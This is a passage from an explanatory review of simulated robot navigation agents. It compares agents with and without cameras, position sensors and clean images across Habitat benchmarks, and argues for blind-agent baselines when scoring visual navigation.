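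The point-goal result is limited evidence about cameras because the camera agent was weak. After 230 million steps, the agent of Atanov and colleagues had probably not yet learned to get distances from colour images. In *DD-PPO*, a colour-camera agent trained for 2.5 billion steps reached an SPL of 0.920 in new Gibson buildings, though these are easier. The depth-camera agent in the comparison with the 2023 blind agent scored 83.0 in Matterport3D. A few light sensors could therefore replace the camera of Atanov and colleagues' agent, but they may not replace one that an agent uses well.

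### Removing the position sensor

Removing an agent's position-and-heading sensor hurts its performance far more than removing its camera. In *DD-PPO*, an agent with a colour camera but no position-and-heading sensor had an SPL of 0 after 100 million training steps and only 0.15 after 2.5 billion. The same kind of agent scored above 0.9 with the sensor.

Partsey and colleagues separated the loss of the position sensor from the task's other difficulties. They used a harder version of the task, with noise in the camera images and the robot's movements, and no sliding along walls. An agent given its true position still succeeded in 99.8% of Gibson validation episodes, with an SPL of 80. Even a planner with the building's true map reached an SPL of only about 84, because noisy movements make it impossible to follow the shortest path exactly. Noise therefore did not make the realistic task hard.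 Early attempts to use standard methods without a position sensor had succeeded in only about 5% of episodes.

To replace the sensor, they trained a separate network to do visual odometry, which means estimating movement from images. The network compares two successive colour-and-depth images and estimates how far the robot has moved and turned. Adding up these estimates gives a position, which the researchers passed to the navigation agent in place of the sensor reading. They didn't retrain the agent. Their improvements raised success on the validation episodes from 64% to 96%:

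| Odometry network | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Basic version, 0.5 million training pairs | 64.0% |
| Also receives the robot's last action | 72.1% |
| Also uses mirrored and reversed image pairs | 77.0% |
| 1.5 million training pairs | 85.2% |
| Larger network | 88.0% |
| 5 million training pairs | 96.0% |

On the test episodes of the 2021 Habitat Challenge, a public competition, the system reached 94% success and an SPL of 74. The best published success rate before that was 71.7%.

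A camera can therefore supply the agent's position, but estimating position this way is harder than detecting obstacles. When Partsey and colleagues moved their system from Gibson to Matterport3D without retraining, an agent given its true position succeeded in 94.4% of episodes, while the success rate of the agent that relied on visual odometry fell to 79.4%. On a real robot, the full system succeeded in only one of nine episodes, although it covered 92% of the distance to the goal on average. It avoided obstacles well and mostly failed by stopping in the wrong place.

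Small errors are enough to cause this. If the goal is ten metres away in a straight line and the estimated heading is off by a little over 2 degrees, the agent will aim for a point more than 0.36 metres from the goal, which is outside the permitted distance. Unlike hitting a wall, this error gives the agent no sign that anything is wrong.

Partsey and colleagues don't report a blind agent. If such an agent had no position readings, noisy movements would soon make its step count unreliable. Even if it were given its true position, it might do worse than in the standard task, because either a wall or noise could shorten a forward step. Wijmans and colleagues list the lack of movement noise as a limitation of their 2023 experiments. Training their blind agent with true positions and noisy movements would show how much its success depends on perfectly regular steps.

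### Bad images and no images

Corrupting an agent's images is another way to measure how much it needs its camera. Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues did this in *ROBUSTNAV* (2021) with agents trained on clean images in simulated apartments. The point-goal agents had position and heading sensors. In the versions that also had a depth camera, they corrupted only the colour image.

| Change to the colour image | Point-goal, colour only | Point-goal, colour and depth | Object-finding, colour and depth |
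|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 98.5% | 35.6% |
| Low light | 94.4% | 99.5% | 21.6% |
| Out of focus | 75.9% | 99.1% | 19.2% |
| Speckle noise | 67.4% | 98.7% | 18.6% |
| Narrower view | 42.5% | 89.1% | 9.9% |
| Dirt or water on the lens | 33.6% | 98.9% | 21.1% |

This pattern fits the division into three needs. The depth image shows where the obstacles are, so a point-goal agent with one can do without a good colour image. An object-finding agent also has to recognise its goal, so a clean depth image doesn't make up for the loss of colour.

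Point-goal navigation also needs less detail than recognition does. Speckle noise cut the accuracy of a standard image classifier from 69.8% to 7.8%, but the colour-only navigation agent still reached two-thirds of its goals.

The agent was never trained with a dirty lens, and misleading images can be worse than none, so the 33.6% does not show that the task is nearly impossible without good vision. *ROBUSTNAV* has no blind baseline, but the blind agent in *Habitat* reached 62% of its goals in Gibson after the same amount of training, on routes averaging 7.0 metres. The apartment routes were at most 9.6 metres long. The step limits differed, at 300 and 500, but a blind agent trained in these apartments could plausibly have beaten the sighted agent with the dirty lens.

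When Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained the agent for about 166,000 more steps with the dirty lens, success rose from 33.6% to 91.8%, so most of the loss came from the agent's reaction to unfamiliar images. The dirty images may still have shown enough of the obstacles, or the agent may have learned to rely less on the images. Training a blind agent in the same apartments would help to separate these explanations. Retraining with a narrower view raised success only to 72.9%. The narrower view may remove information the agent needs, or the agent may need longer to adapt to it.

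Depth images can mislead an agent too. When the *Habitat* researchers added strong noise to the depth camera without retraining the agent, its SPL dropped to 0.12 in Gibson, far below the blind agent's 0.42. Blanking a trained agent's images, as in the iSEE experiments, can mislead it in the same way, so researchers have to train an agent without vision to find out how much vision a task requires.

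### The blind score as a floor

A blind agent's score shows how much of a sighted agent's score could have come without seeing. Evaluators should therefore read a visual navigation benchmark from that score upwards, not from zero. Atanov and colleagues do something similar when they compare sensor designs, on a scale where the blind agent scores 0 and the best design scores 1:

visual gain = (agent's score − blind score) / (best score − blind score)

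Applying this to the SPL figures for Gibson in *Habitat* changes how they look:

| Agent | SPL | Visual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.42 | 0% |
| Colour camera | 0.46 | 11% |
| Conventional mapping and planning | 0.51 | 24% |
| Colour and depth | 0.70 | 76% |
| Depth | 0.79 | 100% |

The colour-camera agent gained almost nothing over an agent with no camera, even though its SPL was more than half the depth agent's. *Habitat* notes how small the gain was and suggests that the colour-camera agent and the agent with no camera both relied mostly on the position sensor.

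In Matterport3D, the best sighted agent in *Habitat* had an SPL of 0.54, compared with 0.25 for the blind agent. Four years later, a blind agent scored 0.629 on the same episodes, so an SPL of 0.54 is not evidence of sight on its own. The later agent was allowed four times as many steps and had far more training, so its score does not prove that the 2019 agents made no use of their cameras. A fair baseline requires a blind agent with the same step limit, training data and amount of training as the sighted one. Evaluators should also report the baseline by route length, since a blind agent may do well on short routes and badly on long ones.

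A poorly trained blind agent can make vision look more important than it is. *Navigation Agents for the Visually Impaired* (2019) describes agents that learn to find doors in a simulator of city sidewalks. The best type received images, visible text and GPS readings, and succeeded in 74.9% of episodes after 2 million training steps. Every type with images averaged above 55%, while the type without images did worse than a random walk, which succeeded in 5.7%. The paper concludes that images are important for this task, and they probably are. But the random walk doesn't use images either, so the blind agent's lower score underestimates what is possible without them. A blind agent trained for longer might do better than the random walk.
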